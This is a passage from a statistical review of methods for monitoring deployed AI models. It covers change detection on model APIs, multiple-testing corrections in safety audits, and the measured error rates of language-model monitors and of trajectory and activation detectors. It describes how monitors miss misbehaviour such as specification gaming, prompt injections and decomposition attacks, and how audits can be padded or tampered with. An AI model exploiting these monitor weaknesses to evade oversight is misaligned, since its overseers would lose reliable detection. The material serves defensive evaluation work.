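The test also requires access to the original model or its stored answers. Richter and colleagues caution that it is not designed to detect backdoors, which may never show up on ordinary prompts. Monitoring several behaviours at once requires either a joint test or a correction for multiple testing.

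### Learning what to look for

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where the tester does not know which behaviour will change. At each step, its monitor estimates from the data so far what has changed and when, and bets on that estimate. One version uses a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the texts. The bet's payoff is the difference between the new observation's score and the average score in a calibration sample of normal cases.

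That average is only an estimate because the calibration sample is finite, so the average run length is guaranteed only in the limit of a large sample. In the experiments where Zhou and colleagues could check it on unchanged data, the average run length was consistent with the target or above it, with just 30 calibration cases.

In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The version with the language model detected the change fastest of the practical monitors, and learned to check whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. A fixed monitor set to detect ambiance from the start was slower, because the text chosen to describe the change poorly matched how the monitor represented reviews.

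Zhou and colleagues also studied an AI system that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, using notes from 60 days before and after a known update. All the adaptive monitors detected the update substantially faster than the fixed ones. The proposed questions indicated that rheumatologists restructured notes and cut unnecessary content less often after the update. This matched the rheumatologists' reports, and few field studies have such confirmation. But Zhou and colleagues warn that a monitor may pick up something correlated with the real cause.

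### Monitoring commercial models every hour

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* is the largest field study here. Its hourly checks of 189 endpoints found the 37 suspected changes mentioned earlier. Each check sends the letter "x" and requests one token of output and the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These values fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the monitor averages each token's log probability over 24 hourly checks. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between these averages and those from the previous 24 checks.

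The monitor flagged a change when the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. False alarms would be practically impossible at that threshold if the statistic followed a normal distribution, but there is no reason to expect that it does in real use, where a server may send some requests to different hardware and consecutive windows share most of their data.

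The rule's false positive rate is unknown because no provider confirmed or denied a change. Even if all 37 flags were false, the rate would be roughly one false alarm per endpoint every 14 months, since the endpoints were observed for 42.8 years in total. Two of the suspected changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, which suggests they were real. Another was probably a superficial change in how the service converted tokens to text.

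The miss rate in the field is also unknown. The monitor could miss a gradual change because it compares each day with the one before. A CUSUM chart with a fixed baseline would add up such small differences, and the study lists CUSUM as an option for future work.

Laboratory tests provide the missing ground truth, but only for five small models. Across 290 altered versions of these models, the area under the ROC curve was 0.915 for this method, 0.878 for a test on algebra questions and 0.670 for the kernel test. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with this method, $332 with the algebra test and $146 with the kernel test.

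The low cost depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. A provider could also recognise the one-letter prompt and keep giving it the same answer after changing the model.

### Guarantee, delay and cost

| Method | False alarms on a normal model | Delay after a change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned looks with Pocock's thresholds | 5% over all planned looks | At least until the next look | Set by the plan |
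| CUSUM, constructed example | One every 460 days on average | 6 days on average | 100 prompts a day |
| Single bet, threshold 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever raising one | 4 to 5 days if the change is there from the start, weeks if it comes later | 100 prompts a day |
| Shiryaev–Roberts bets, threshold 36,500 | At most one a year on average | At most 14 days on average | 100 prompts a day |
| Richter and colleagues | At most a 5% chance of ever raising one | Hundreds of prompts or more | Answers from both models, plus scoring |
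| *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* | Unknown in the field | Up to about a day for a sudden change | $0.14 a year per endpoint |

*The delays in the CUSUM and the two betting rows are for a rise in refusals from 2% to 4%. All guarantees assume that the null hypothesis describes normal behaviour correctly.*

A single bet suits a one-off decision, such as whether to approve an update, because the tester can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts is better for a model in service, since its behaviour may change at any time. CUSUM is simple if the tester knows the distribution of normal behaviour well. The betting versions are safer if the tester can state only a limit on normal behaviour or wants to adapt the bets.

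A tester can also combine a cheap monitor with a more expensive test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* recommends using its method to trigger fuller investigations. In the constructed example, a tester could run the 500-prompt refusal test on new answers after each alarm. If random noise in the log probabilities caused the alarm, the refusal test would confirm it only 4.7% of the time. The refusal test would also miss most real changes that don't affect the refusal rate.

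## Testing many behaviours at once

An audit of a new model version usually covers many behaviours, and each one needs its own test. In a hypothetical example, an auditor checks 40 behaviours in five languages, using 200 tests with a 5% false positive rate each. If the model is normal, the audit raises 10 false flags on average. If the tests are also independent, the probability of raising none is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500.

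Ten flags are therefore no evidence against this model, even though each has a p-value below 0.05. The auditor needs stricter thresholds, and how strict they should be depends on which error matters for the decision.

### Two error rates for a set of tests

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false flag in a set of tests. It suits decisions that a single flag can settle, such as whether to certify a release. If a company blocks a release whenever its audit flags anything, and the audit runs 200 uncorrected tests, the company will block nearly every normal model. Keeping the family-wise error rate at 5% limits these mistaken blocks to one normal model in 20.

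The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of flags that are false, counted as zero when nothing is flagged. It suits an audit that produces a list of things to investigate, because someone with 40 flags to check can tolerate two false ones. A procedure that regularly gave this result would have a false discovery rate of 5% and a family-wise error rate close to 100%.

If no behaviour is anomalous, the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, because every flag is false and even one flag makes the share of false flags 100%. A procedure with a 5% false discovery rate therefore flags a completely normal model in at most 5% of audits. The false discovery rate is an average over many audits, so an audit can occasionally produce only false flags.

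### Four procedures

Each procedure starts from m p-values and a target error rate α.

- *Bonferroni*: flag every test with a p-value of at most α/m.
- *Holm*: sort the p-values from lowest to highest. Compare the lowest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on. Stop at the first one above its threshold and flag those before it.
- *Benjamini–Hochberg*: sort the p-values and find the highest rank k whose p-value is at most kα/m. Flag the k lowest.
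- *Benjamini–Yekutieli*: do the same after dividing α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m.

Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate. Under Bonferroni, each normal behaviour has at most an α/m chance of being flagged, and across at most m normal behaviours these chances add up to at most α. Holm can raise its threshold after each flag because only normal behaviours can produce false flags. If m₀ behaviours are normal, at most m − m₀ flags can come before the first false one, so the threshold for that flag is at most α/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ normal p-values is that low is at most α.

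The other two procedures control the false discovery rate. If k of the m behaviours are flagged at a threshold of kα/m, the normal behaviours produce at most about kα false flags, or a share α of all flags.

Here are the thresholds for ten p-values and a 5% target:

| P-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
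| 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| **Flags** | **2** | **2** | **5** | **1** |

*Constructed example. The other four p-values, 0.21, 0.38, 0.55 and 0.80, are above all their thresholds.*

Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the tester finds the largest p-value that passes its own threshold, then flags that result and every result with a smaller p-value. If the third-smallest p-value were 0.017, it would be above its threshold of 0.015, but the tester would still flag it because the fifth passes.

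Benjamini–Hochberg flags the same five tests here as no correction would, because half of the p-values are low. If the same five p-values appeared in the audit of 200 tests and all the others were 0.09 or higher, none of the four procedures would flag anything. A normal model would produce about ten p-values below 0.05 in 200 tests, so five are unremarkable.

### When the tests depend on one another

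Tests in one audit are rarely independent. If a model behaves the same way in all five languages, one false flag can appear five times. In the extreme case where the languages always agree, a normal model still gets 10 false flags on average, but they come in groups of five. The probability of at least one false flag falls to 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%.

Bonferroni and Holm work under any dependence between the p-values, because their proofs rely only on adding up probabilities. Benjamini–Hochberg needs the p-values to be independent or positively dependent in a particular way. Roughly, a higher p-value for a normal case must never make the other p-values tend to be lower.

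Conformal p-values depend on one another when they share a baseline. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this dependence is harmless. They add one normal new case to the baseline. Its rank in this enlarged pool is random and independent of how the other new cases rank against the pool. Each other case's p-value depends on how many scores in the original baseline are at least as high as its own. To get that number, they count such scores in the pool and subtract one if the added case is among them. The lower the added case's score, the higher its own p-value, and the fewer of the other cases this subtraction applies to. As the added case's p-value rises, the other p-values can therefore only rise or stay the same.

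Benjamini–Hochberg thus keeps its guarantee on these p-values, but Fisher's method does not. Bates and colleagues calculate that the p-values of two normal cases have a correlation of only 1/(n + 2) when the baseline has n cases. Fisher's method adds up evidence from every case, so the effect of even a tiny correlation builds up in a large batch.

An unlucky baseline can still give too many false flags, but the upward-adjusted p-values described earlier also solve this problem. Once the baseline is fixed, new cases are independent of each other, so any procedure that assumes independence is valid for these p-values, with high probability over the choice of baseline.

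The proof covers many cases scored by one scorer, whereas an audit of 40 behaviours may use 40 scorers. A model that refuses more requests will also comply with fewer harmful ones, so the results of tests for a rise in refusals and a rise in harmful compliance will tend to move in opposite directions. Benjamini–Yekutieli controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between tests, but for 200 tests it amounts to running Benjamini–Hochberg with a target of 0.85% instead of 5%. The same theory implies that Benjamini–Hochberg with a 5% target has a false discovery rate of at most 29% for those 200 tests.

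### Reweighted baselines and tampering

A tester whose traffic has changed can keep using an old baseline by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that have become more common. In the earlier example, the English share of prompts fell from 90% to 70%. Each English baseline case would get a weight of 0.7/0.9, and each non-English case would get a weight of 0.3/0.1, about 3.9 times the English weight.

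Lim (2026) proves in *Almost Controlled* that Benjamini–Hochberg can exceed its target false discovery rate on conformal p-values weighted in this way. In the clearer of two exact counterexamples, which has 80 baseline cases and 8 tests, the false discovery rate is 11.4% against a target of 10%. That example involves selecting promising cases rather than flagging anomalies, and its largest weight is 137 times the smallest.

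With ordinary weights the excess is probably small. Lim searched numerically for bad cases and found that, if the ratio B of the largest to the smallest weight is at most a tenth of n, the relative excess stays below

0.17 × √(Bm/(nα)).

For the change in languages, with 4,000 baseline cases, 200 tests and a 5% target, the formula gives a false discovery rate of at most about 6.7%. The formula is a rule of thumb without a guarantee, and the bound that Lim proves is about ten times looser.

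Deliberate tampering can do more damage because the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold depends on all the p-values. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (Chen, Szechtman and Seri, 2025) studies an attacker who makes a few normal cases look anomalous. Each added low p-value can raise the threshold and cause the procedure to flag other normal cases too.

The attack was tested on a fraud detector that uses conformal p-values with a 10% target. Each test set had 1,000 card transactions, 100 of them fraudulent. Altering 20 p-values raised the average share of flags that were false from 9% to 31% and the number of flags from 58 to 89, so about 11 of the extra flags fell on transactions the attacker had not touched. Under Bonferroni, the same 20 alterations could add at most 20 flags, because its threshold is fixed.

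The attack works best when the real anomalies are faint. In simulations where they were only one standard deviation from normal on average, altering one p-value in 1,000 raised the false discovery rate to 75%. Benjamini–Hochberg seldom flags anything in that situation, so the false flag created by the attacker is often the only one. Chen and colleagues assume the attacker sees every p-value and knows which cases are normal, but few real attackers would have that information.

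### What strict thresholds cost

A Bonferroni correction over 200 tests requires a p-value of 0.00025 or less. A conformal p-value can never be below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of baseline cases, so each test needs at least 3,999 of them. With that minimum, a test flags only a case that scores higher than every baseline case. If the auditor uses a separate baseline for each language, the audit needs about 20,000 baseline cases in total, each scored for 40 behaviours.

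Benjamini–Hochberg can work with fewer baseline cases if several tests reach the minimum p-value together. With 999 baseline cases, it needs at least four p-values of 0.001. Benjamini–Yekutieli needs about 23,500 baseline cases to flag a single test on its own.

Other ways of controlling the family-wise error rate are unlikely to allow a much looser threshold than Bonferroni's. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that conformal tests of separate normal cases become nearly independent as the baseline grows. For 200 independent tests, the exact threshold is 1 − 0.95^(1/200), or 0.000256, barely above Bonferroni's 0.00025.

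Strict thresholds also reduce power. Suppose each of the 200 tests works like the 500-prompt refusal test, with a normal rate of 2%. Bonferroni raises the boundary from 16 refusals to 23, and the power to detect a rise to 4% falls from 85% to 28%. Restoring 85% power takes roughly 1,400 prompts per test. Benjamini–Hochberg reduces power less if many behaviours have changed. If 20 of the 200 rates have risen to 4%, its boundary will usually be 20 or 21 refusals, and its power about 50%.

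### Tests that arrive one at a time

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values before it can flag any behaviour. A team that investigates a new suspected behaviour every few days has to decide on each one before it has the later results.

Applying the procedure separately to each week's tests does not control the false discovery rate for the whole year. If the model is normal all year, each week has a 5% chance of at least one flag, so the chance of at least one flag in 52 independent weeks is 93%. Any flag would be false, so the false discovery rate for the year is also 93%.

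The team can instead divide the 5% among all future tests, for example by giving test number t a threshold of 0.05/(t(t + 1)). The first three thresholds are 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. The thresholds never add up to more than 5%, so the family-wise error rate stays below 5% however long the testing lasts. But the hundredth test has a threshold of only 0.0005%.

A less strict rule, LOND, controls the false discovery rate. It multiplies each of these thresholds by one plus the number of flags raised so far. If test t comes after D flags and raises a false one, the final number of flags is at least D + 1, so this flag adds at most 1/(D + 1) to the false share. The chance that test t raises a false flag is at most 0.05(D + 1)/(t(t + 1)). Test t therefore adds at most the product of the two, 0.05/(t(t + 1)), to the expected false share, and these bounds again add up to at most 5% across all tests.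 The proof requires each p-value to be valid whatever the earlier results were, which holds if every test uses fresh, independent data.

The order of the tests now matters. LOND flags three of the ten p-values in the table if they arrive from lowest to highest, but none if they arrive from highest to lowest, because the threshold has shrunk to 0.00045 by the time the p-value of 0.001 arrives. Other rules, such as alpha-investing, treat the error rate as an allowance that each test reduces and each flag partly restores. All of these rules are for a series of different questions, and checking a single behaviour repeatedly requires the methods of the previous section.

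### Comparisons nobody counts

A correction works only if m counts every comparison that could have led to a flag. In a hypothetical example, an auditor tests every combination of three definitions of a refusal, four sets of prompts and five languages, then reports the one with the lowest p-value, 0.002. For a model that behaves normally, the lowest of 60 independent p-values is 0.002 or less about 11% of the time.

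The auditor may not even have calculated the other 59. Someone who notices that the Portuguese answers seem odd and tests only those has run one test. But they would have tested another language if the data had come out differently, so the true number of comparisons is larger than one.

Selective reporting can also hide a problem. Mayo's *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* discusses "fairness hacking" in audits for discrimination. An auditor who tries enough sensitive attributes, such as age, race and sex, and enough measures of fairness can find a spurious difference or avoid finding a real one. Corrections for multiple tests cannot make up for results the auditor leaves out.

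Mayo points to two statistical remedies, which are to register the analysis in advance and to adjust the error rates for the search. A model audit's registered plan should name the behaviours, scorers, prompts, subgroups, thresholds and correction for multiple testing. An auditor who wants to explore can hold out part of the data, search the rest freely and then test only the best candidates on the held-out part. The auditor can instead test them on a new sample of answers, which works even when the idea came from data that others have already seen.

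Some searches need no correction. Mayo's example is searching a DNA database for a match with a sample from a crime. The crime is known to be real, and a reliable method is unlikely to match the wrong person. Searching a million chat logs for the one containing a particular leaked password is similar, because the leak is known to have happened and an accidental match is almost impossible.

Readers can allow for multiple comparisons if an audit gives the total number of tests. The study of translated requests to agent guards, described earlier, found significant changes in 39 of 77 combinations. It checked two error rates for each combination, so uncorrected tests at 5% would produce at most about eight such combinations by chance, on average. Readers can do the same with a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, only if it gives the number of evaluations the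 developer ran, including any it did not report.

### A flag that depends on the count

Kübler and colleagues give the p-values for all 17 model variants in their main experiments, so readers can see how a correction for multiple testing would change the results. One variant, w8a16, is Llama-3.1 8B with its weights compressed to 8 bits. Its accuracy fell by only 0.11 percentage points. The three combined tests on six benchmarks gave p-values of 0.013, 0.014 and 0.21, and a single p-value below 0.05 is enough to flag a variant. Most of the evidence comes from the GPQA science benchmark, where scores fell on 17 questions and rose on 4.

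If all 17 variants were as good as the originals, a rule with a false positive rate of up to 15% would be expected to flag up to two or three of them. Bonferroni over 17 comparisons requires a p-value of at most 0.0029, which removes the flag on w8a16, as do Holm and Benjamini–Yekutieli. Benjamini–Hochberg, applied to the p-values from Fisher's method, keeps the flag. The p-value for w8a16 is the seventh lowest, so its threshold is 7 × 0.05/17, or 0.021. The threshold is this high because six other variants have much stronger evidence of damage.

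The right correction depends on the question. An engineer who planned from the start to use only w8a16 has to correct for three p-values, and 3 × 0.0133 is 0.04, which is still low enough to flag. Someone searching all 17 variants for damage should correct for the p-values from all 17.

Other data suggest that the loss may be real. A variant labelled "w816", presumably the same one, scored 58.2% on TruthfulQA, which is not one of the six benchmarks, against the original's 59.2% (p = 0.0014). The evidence is weaker for the 0.3-point drop in the 70B model with an 8-bit cache. Its p-value of 0.025 on the pooled test is also the seventh lowest of 17, and it misses the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold of 0.021.

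### Whether correction hides real problems

In a safety audit, a miss may be worse than a false alarm, and correcting for multiple tests makes misses more common. In the constructed audit, the Bonferroni correction misses 72% of the rises to 4%, compared with 15% for uncorrected tests. A developer could exploit this by padding an audit with tests that the model is sure to pass, since every extra test lowers the p-value threshold for the others.

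The auditor can recover most of the lost power with a modest number of extra prompts by testing in two stages. The first stage runs all 200 tests at the usual 5% level, and the second tests each flagged behaviour again on 1,000 fresh prompts. If ten behaviours are flagged, a threshold of 0.5% for each second test keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%. The two stages together detect a rise to 4% about 75% of the time, compared with 28% for the single-stage audit with Bonferroni, and use about 110,000 prompts instead of 100,000.

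The auditor can also divide the 5% unequally. If the five tests for the most serious behaviours share half of it, each gets a threshold of 0.5% and a power of 53%. The power of each of the other 195 tests falls from 28% to 21%.

Some behaviours, such as helping with a biological weapon, are serious enough that a developer would investigate any p-value below 0.05. An auditor can reasonably leave these out of the correction and accept the extra false alarms. The auditor has to choose them before seeing the results, because exempting a behaviour after it produces a p-value of 0.03 is another form of selective reporting.

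## Measured error rates and the share of flags that are false

The probability that a flag is correct depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate of anomalies. Anomalies are usually very rare in ordinary use, so most flags can be false even when the detector seldom makes a mistake.

### From error rates to precision

*Precision* is the share of flags that are correct. A detector produces correct flags at a rate of base rate × power, and false ones at a rate of (1 − base rate) × false positive rate. Therefore

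precision = (base rate × power) / (base rate × power + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate).

The share of flags that are false is one minus the precision, and its expected value is the false discovery rate from the previous section.

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a million agent sessions a month, of which 100 are bad. Its detector has 90% power and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 90 of the bad sessions and about 10,000 of the 999,900 normal ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

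Even if the detector caught all 100 bad sessions, its precision would still be about 1% at the same false positive rate. For half the flags to be correct at 90% power, the detector could flag only 90 normal sessions, so its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. A rate that low would also be hard to demonstrate, because by the rule that required 59 normal cases to certify a 5% rate, the company would need about 33,000 normal sessions without a false alarm.

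| Base rate | False positive rate 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

*Constructed example: precision at 90% power.*

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a flag is correct equal the base-rate odds multiplied by the ratio of power to the false positive rate. This ratio is 90 in the example, so a flag multiplies the odds that a session is bad by 90, from 1:9,999 to about 1:111.

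The base rate is rarely known, and counting flags will not reveal it when it is this low. With no bad sessions, the detector would raise 10,000 flags on average, with a standard deviation of about 100. The 100 bad sessions add 89 to that average, which is less than the normal month-to-month variation.

### Language models as monitors

Many operators ask a second language model to read an AI system's work and decide whether it misbehaved. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models in this role on 3,010 samples. The samples come in pairs for the same task, one showing misbehaviour and the other normal behaviour. The misbehaviour includes harmful answers, insecure code, accepting a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, and *specification gaming* (exploiting a loophole in the task instead of doing it).

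The monitors with fewer misses tended to have more false alarms (the correlation was −0.54). Yang and colleagues give exact figures for four models from 2024 and 2025 with two prompts, one for a verdict alone and the other for a verdict with quoted evidence.

| Monitor | Verdict only: false positive rate | Verdict only: miss rate | With evidence: false positive rate | With evidence: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
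| GPT-4o-mini | 32% | 36% | 50% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 17% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 15% | 58% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 39% | 30% | 36% | 20% |

Asking for evidence mostly traded misses for false alarms, although Qwen3-14B had lower rates of both. In all eight cases, power was only 1.5 to 2.4 times the false positive rate. In the constructed example, a flag from the best of these monitors would raise the probability that a session is bad from 0.01% to about 0.024%.

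Some flags counted as false alarms may be correct. The "normal" answers to harmful requests come from a data set in which people chose the better of two answers, and the better answer is not always harmless. This problem cannot explain the results on specification gaming, where two experts had to agree on the label and DeepSeek-V3 still flagged 65% of the normal samples.

Miss rates also vary widely between kinds of misbehaviour, which the averages don't show. With the simple prompt, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of the safety violations and 33% of the cases where a model gave in to a suggested answer. Training a monitor on one kind of misbehaviour can make it worse at detecting another. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise insecure code. Its miss rate on that task fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false positives, but it then missed 86% of the specification gaming in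 code.

A monitor that has to prevent harm has less evidence to use. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) shows monitors only the steps before an agent's first openly unethical act. Its 1,000 trajectories (records of an agent's steps) cover five areas, including law and cybersecurity, and each unethical trajectory has an ethical counterpart. The paper reports miss rates, and precision at a base rate of 8%, the approximate share of malicious queries in real chatbot traffic. Models probably misbehave less often than users do, so precision in practice would be lower.

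None of the seven monitors in that comparison had both a miss rate of 25% or less and a precision of 70% or more. Gemma3-27B missed only 14% of the unethical trajectories, but its precision was 35%, which implies a false positive rate of about 14%. GPT-5.4 missed 31% and raised no false flags, so its precision was 100%.

That 100% precision would not carry over to a lower base rate. Even a test that found no false flags among 1,000 ethical trajectories would be consistent with an actual false positive rate of up to 0.3%. At that rate, precision would be about 95% if 8% of cases were bad, but only about 2% in the constructed example with 100 bad sessions in a million.

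The timing of a flag also matters, since a flag raised after an agent has emailed stolen passwords is too late. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, count a detection as timely only if the first flag falls between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the harmful goal. They tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts. Some transcripts contain decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and others contain prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output.

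Monitors that judged the agent's actions were good at separating harmful from harmless transcripts, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.95 for decomposition attacks and 0.99 for injections. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52 on injections, barely better than guessing. On decomposition attacks, all the monitors timed their first flag poorly. A miss rate that counts a flag anywhere in the session as a success is therefore too optimistic for an operator who wants to stop the harm.

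### Detectors of unusual action sequences

A smaller, specialised model can learn what normal sequences of actions look like and check new ones much faster than a general language model. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained one on 5,752 normal agent plans. The model converts the task and the steps into two lists of numbers, then scores how well the lists match and how accurately it can reconstruct the steps. It should therefore detect plans that do not fit the task and plans that make no sense. Each check takes 32 milliseconds, compared with more than half a second for the language models in the same test.

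Advani tested the method on 1,000 normal plans and 836 copies into which GPT-5 had inserted one to three faulty steps, such as closing the music app in the middle of a search for new releases. Of the plans the method flagged, 94% were faulty, and it missed 9% of the faulty plans. These figures imply that it flagged about 5% of the normal plans, a rate the paper does not state. If 1% of plans were faulty, only about 16% of flags would be correct at the same error rates.

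The detector missed 14% of the real agent failures in one external collection and 8% in another. Neither collection contains normal runs, so a detector that flagged every run would have had a miss rate of zero. This detector may also flag plans from an unfamiliar system whether or not they are faulty, so its false positive rate on normal runs from the systems in these collections could be much higher than 5%.

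Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 63,484 trajectories, half of them normal. They made the anomalies by altering a step and having a language model continue from there. These included wrong actions, pointless loops and continuing after the task was finished or had become impossible. Precision was 82.9% and power 82.5%, so the false positive and miss rates average about 17%. If both rates were 17% and 1% of trajectories were anomalous, precision would be about 5%.

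When Liu and colleagues trained the detector without tasks in simulated physical environments, it still did nearly as well on them. This is encouraging, but the same procedure created the anomalies in every task area, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise traces of that procedure, which real failures would not have.

### Detectors that read internal activations

A model can give a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* is meant to identify such answers from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process text. The tester records activations on trusted cases, describes their usual range, and flags a new case whose activations fall outside it. The method requires no examples of the bad behaviour.

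Researchers have tested anomaly detectors on "quirky" models, which they fine-tune to make systematic mistakes in one context but not in another. For example, a model may answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and wrongly when it mentions Bob. The baseline contains only prompts that mention Alice, and the detector has to flag those that mention Bob.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) compared many ways of summarising and scoring the activations. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. A tester who does not know what the anomaly will look like therefore cannot know which detector to choose. Even a good result is hard to interpret, because changing the name in the prompt also alters the activations.

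Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used a similar method to find silent failures, in which an agent leaves a task unfinished without any error message. The agents handled simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop. For each step, the detector calculates

z = √(average of ((hᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)²),

where hᵢ is one of the step's activations, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation in successful runs. The highest z in a run is the run's score.

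On 660 runs, the area under the ROC curve was 0.787, compared with 0.640 for a detector that used only transcript length. Part of the signal came from length, and removing that part lowered the area to 0.679. Performance again varied with the task. For wrong answers to mathematics problems, the area ranged from 0.63 to 0.81, depending on the model.

Naagarajan and Streif reported error rates at fixed thresholds for a detector that combined the activation score with text similarity and tool errors, using an earlier set of 165 runs. At a 10% false positive rate, the detector caught 63% of the failures. By the formula above, its precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs fail and 0.06 if 1% do. A stricter threshold with a 5% false positive rate would raise these values to 0.38 and 0.10.

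The 10% false positive rate is uncertain because only 21 of the 165 runs were successful. Two flags among those 21 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 30%. If 5% of runs fail, the precision could be anywhere from 10% to 74%.

| Detector | Test data | False positive rate | Miss rate | Precision if 1% of cases are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, verdict only | *AutoMonitor-Bench* | 36% | 15% | 2% |
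| Gemma3-27B | *PreAct-Bench* | About 14% (implied) | 14% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | *PreAct-Bench* | None observed | 31% | Unclear |
| *Trajectory Guard* | Plans with inserted faults | About 5% (implied) | 9% | 16% |
| *TrajAD* | Altered trajectories | About 17% (implied) | About 17% | 5% |
| Activations, text and tool errors combined | Silent failures | 10% | 37% | 6% |

*The test data differ in difficulty, so the table does not rank the detectors.*

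### Why F1 scores mislead

Many benchmark papers summarise a detector by its F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × power / (precision + power).

This formula uses the precision measured on the benchmark, where anomalies are usually far more common than in real use. Of the 165 runs above, 87% failed, and the combined detector had an F1 of 0.77. With the same error rates, its F1 would be 0.36 if 5% of runs failed and 0.11 if 1% did.

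A detector can also get a high F1 by flagging everything. On a balanced benchmark, that gives an F1 of 0.667, which is what the small model Qwen3-0.6B scored in all five areas of *PreAct-Bench*. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B scored only 0.455, although about nine in ten of its flags would be correct at an 8% base rate. Flagging everything gives an even higher F1 when most cases are anomalous. Naagarajan and Streif used a language model to judge their 660 runs, 90% of which had failed, and it labelled 99% of them failures. Its F1 would be close to 0.95, yet its scores distinguished failed runs from successful ones no better than chance.

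F1 can also rank the less suitable of two useful monitors higher. On *PreAct-Bench*, Gemma3-27B had an F1 score of 0.839 and GPT-5.4 had 0.815. But at an 8% base rate, Gemma's precision was 35%, while GPT-5.4 raised no false flags. An operator who expects few bad cases would prefer GPT-5.4 despite its higher miss rate.

The same problem affects the paper's conclusion that letting models reason before they answer makes them worse monitors. Reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's F1 from 0.727 to 0.627 and raised its miss rate from 32% to 45%, but it also raised precision at the 8% base rate from 45% to 83%. Reasoning made the model flag less often, which may be an improvement when anomalies are rare. It did make the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B worse, raising the miss rate from 27% to 52% with no gain in precision.

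A threshold chosen by F1 suits the share of anomalies in the validation set, which can be much higher than the share in actual use. Advani chose the threshold with the highest F1 on a validation set in which half the plans were faulty. With that many faulty plans, a 5% false positive rate barely lowers precision, so raising the threshold to avoid false flags would do little to improve F1. If only one plan in a thousand were faulty, the same threshold would produce more than 50 false flags for each correct one.

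Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 for this reason and report power at a false positive rate below 10%. Power and the false positive rate do not depend on how many anomalies a benchmark contains, so a reader can combine them with any base rate. The limit still has to suit the intended use, and a false positive rate of 10% would produce 100,000 false flags in the constructed example.

### Letting review capacity set the threshold

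The time people have to check flags often determines the threshold. If the company in the constructed example can check 500 sessions a month, it can review the 500 with the highest scores, which amounts to setting the threshold at the 500th-highest score.

The stricter threshold also reduces power. If the scores of normal and bad sessions follow normal distributions with equal spread, the top 500 will contain about 61 of the 100 bad sessions, compared with 90 among the original 10,000 flags. Precision rises from 0.9% to 12%, but the miss rate also rises, from 10% to 39%.

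To make half the flags correct with the existing detector, the company would have to raise the threshold until it flagged only about 72 sessions, 36 of them bad. It would then miss 64% of the bad sessions. The false positive rate of 0.009% calculated earlier assumed that power stayed at 90%, which would require a better detector.

Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their detector to rank runs for human review, not to replace it. Ranking helps reviewers make good use of a fixed amount of time, but it always puts some runs at the top, even in a month with no bad ones. The operator should therefore also record how unusual the highest scores are compared with the baseline.

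Review capacity should not be the only basis for the threshold if a missed case could be very serious. In the example, the company can compare the cost of another reviewer with the harm from the 39 bad sessions that the 500 checks leave out.

### Reviewing flags in two stages

A fast detector can screen every session and pass the ones it flags to a slower, more careful reviewer, either a person or a stronger language model. Google's agent anomaly detection uses this two-stage design. The second stage can take much longer on each session because it receives only a small share of them.

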